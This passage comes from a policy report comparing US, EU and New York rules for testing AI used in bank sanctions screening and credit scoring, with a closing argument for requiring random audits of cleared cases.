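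The memorandum was still influencing agency policy in autumn 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September. Its provisions on sharing AI code and models follow M-25-21. The directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply to high-impact systems.

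### Credit scoring and fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores. The same entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore have to meet detailed testing requirements for the model that decides on a customer's loan, but not for the one that blocks the customer's payments. The entry covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to scoring companies for business loans. The list does not name sanctions screening or export licensing.

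Developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for gaps in the data and consider how to address them. Selective labels can make these duties hard to meet. For example, a lender that tested a scorecard only on people it had previously accepted would have trouble showing that its data represented all applicants.

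The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions for use. Developers must test their systems using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify which label to measure it against. A credit score is supposed to predict repayment, so agreement with past loan officers would be weak evidence that it works. Developers of credit-scoring systems can assess their own compliance without an outside examiner, so a poor choice of label could go unnoticed until a regulator investigates.

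These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### New York's rule and supervisors' own tests

New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, is binding and deals directly with sanctions screening. It applies to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, and some other firms such as money transmitters. These firms must test both how they monitor transactions for money laundering and how they filter payments against US sanctions lists. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance each year.

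The tests must be "end-to-end" and take place before and after a firm introduces a system. For sanctions filtering, they include, where relevant, checks of the input data, name-matching logic and threshold settings, and validation of any model. A test on past alerts would not be enough, because it leaves out listed people the filter missed, like those in Huyut's experiment.

Part 504 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require firms to reopen a random sample of dismissed alerts. A firm could test every stage and still accept analysts' past decisions as correct.

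A supervisor can avoid that problem by supplying the test cases itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did this in a review of sanctions controls, published in 2023, that used synthetic data to test firms' screening. Supplying the cases also lets a supervisor compare firms on the same test.

| Instrument | Binding? | Most useful provision for screening | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | Compare outputs with real outcomes | Outcomes nobody observed; generative and agentic AI |
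| OCC framework | No | Monitor rare harmful events as well as averages | Doesn't apply to banks under other supervisors |
| M-25-21 | Yes, with waivers | Test for real-world outcomes and compare with the existing process | Pilots, and tools that agencies don't class as high-impact |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Use data that represent the people the system will score | Fraud detection and sanctions screening |
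| Part 504 | Yes | Test the whole process, including the filter | No required check of dismissed alerts |

### Flexible guidance or binding tests?

Supporters of flexible guidance point out that the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for this reason, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use existing tools to check that banks' AI operates safely.

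Firms can also support voluntary guidance that applies to them. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House science office that applying the earlier model guidance more broadly could increase public trust in financial AI.

A fixed numerical standard would be hard for small institutions to meet. If a regulator required every bank to show that its sanctions system misses fewer than 1% of true matches, each bank would need about 300 known matches with no misses. At roughly 70 matches per million payments, an estimate from the EU figures, a bank that screens 200,000 payments a year would encounter 14 matches annually and need more than 20 years to collect 300. It could plant invented cases instead, but a standard set of them would tempt vendors to build systems that do little more than pass the test.

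Critics think the agencies have left too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to work out how to manage agentic AI themselves. Pape's (2026) *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. These appeals concern AI risks in general, including cyberattacks, so they don't propose a way to test screening systems.

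The better argument for requiring tests by law is that organisations have little reason to run the most informative ones voluntarily. A random audit costs far more than a comparison with old decisions and may expose a bank to a penalty, while much of the harm from missed matches falls on the public.

Regulators could require certain evidence without setting a pass mark. For example, they could make every bank state which label it used, investigate a random sample of cleared cases, and report the number of violations found along with the margin of error. A small bank could use a small sample and report a wide margin. The same requirement would suit a scorecard, a set of fixed rules or a language model, so regulators wouldn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed.
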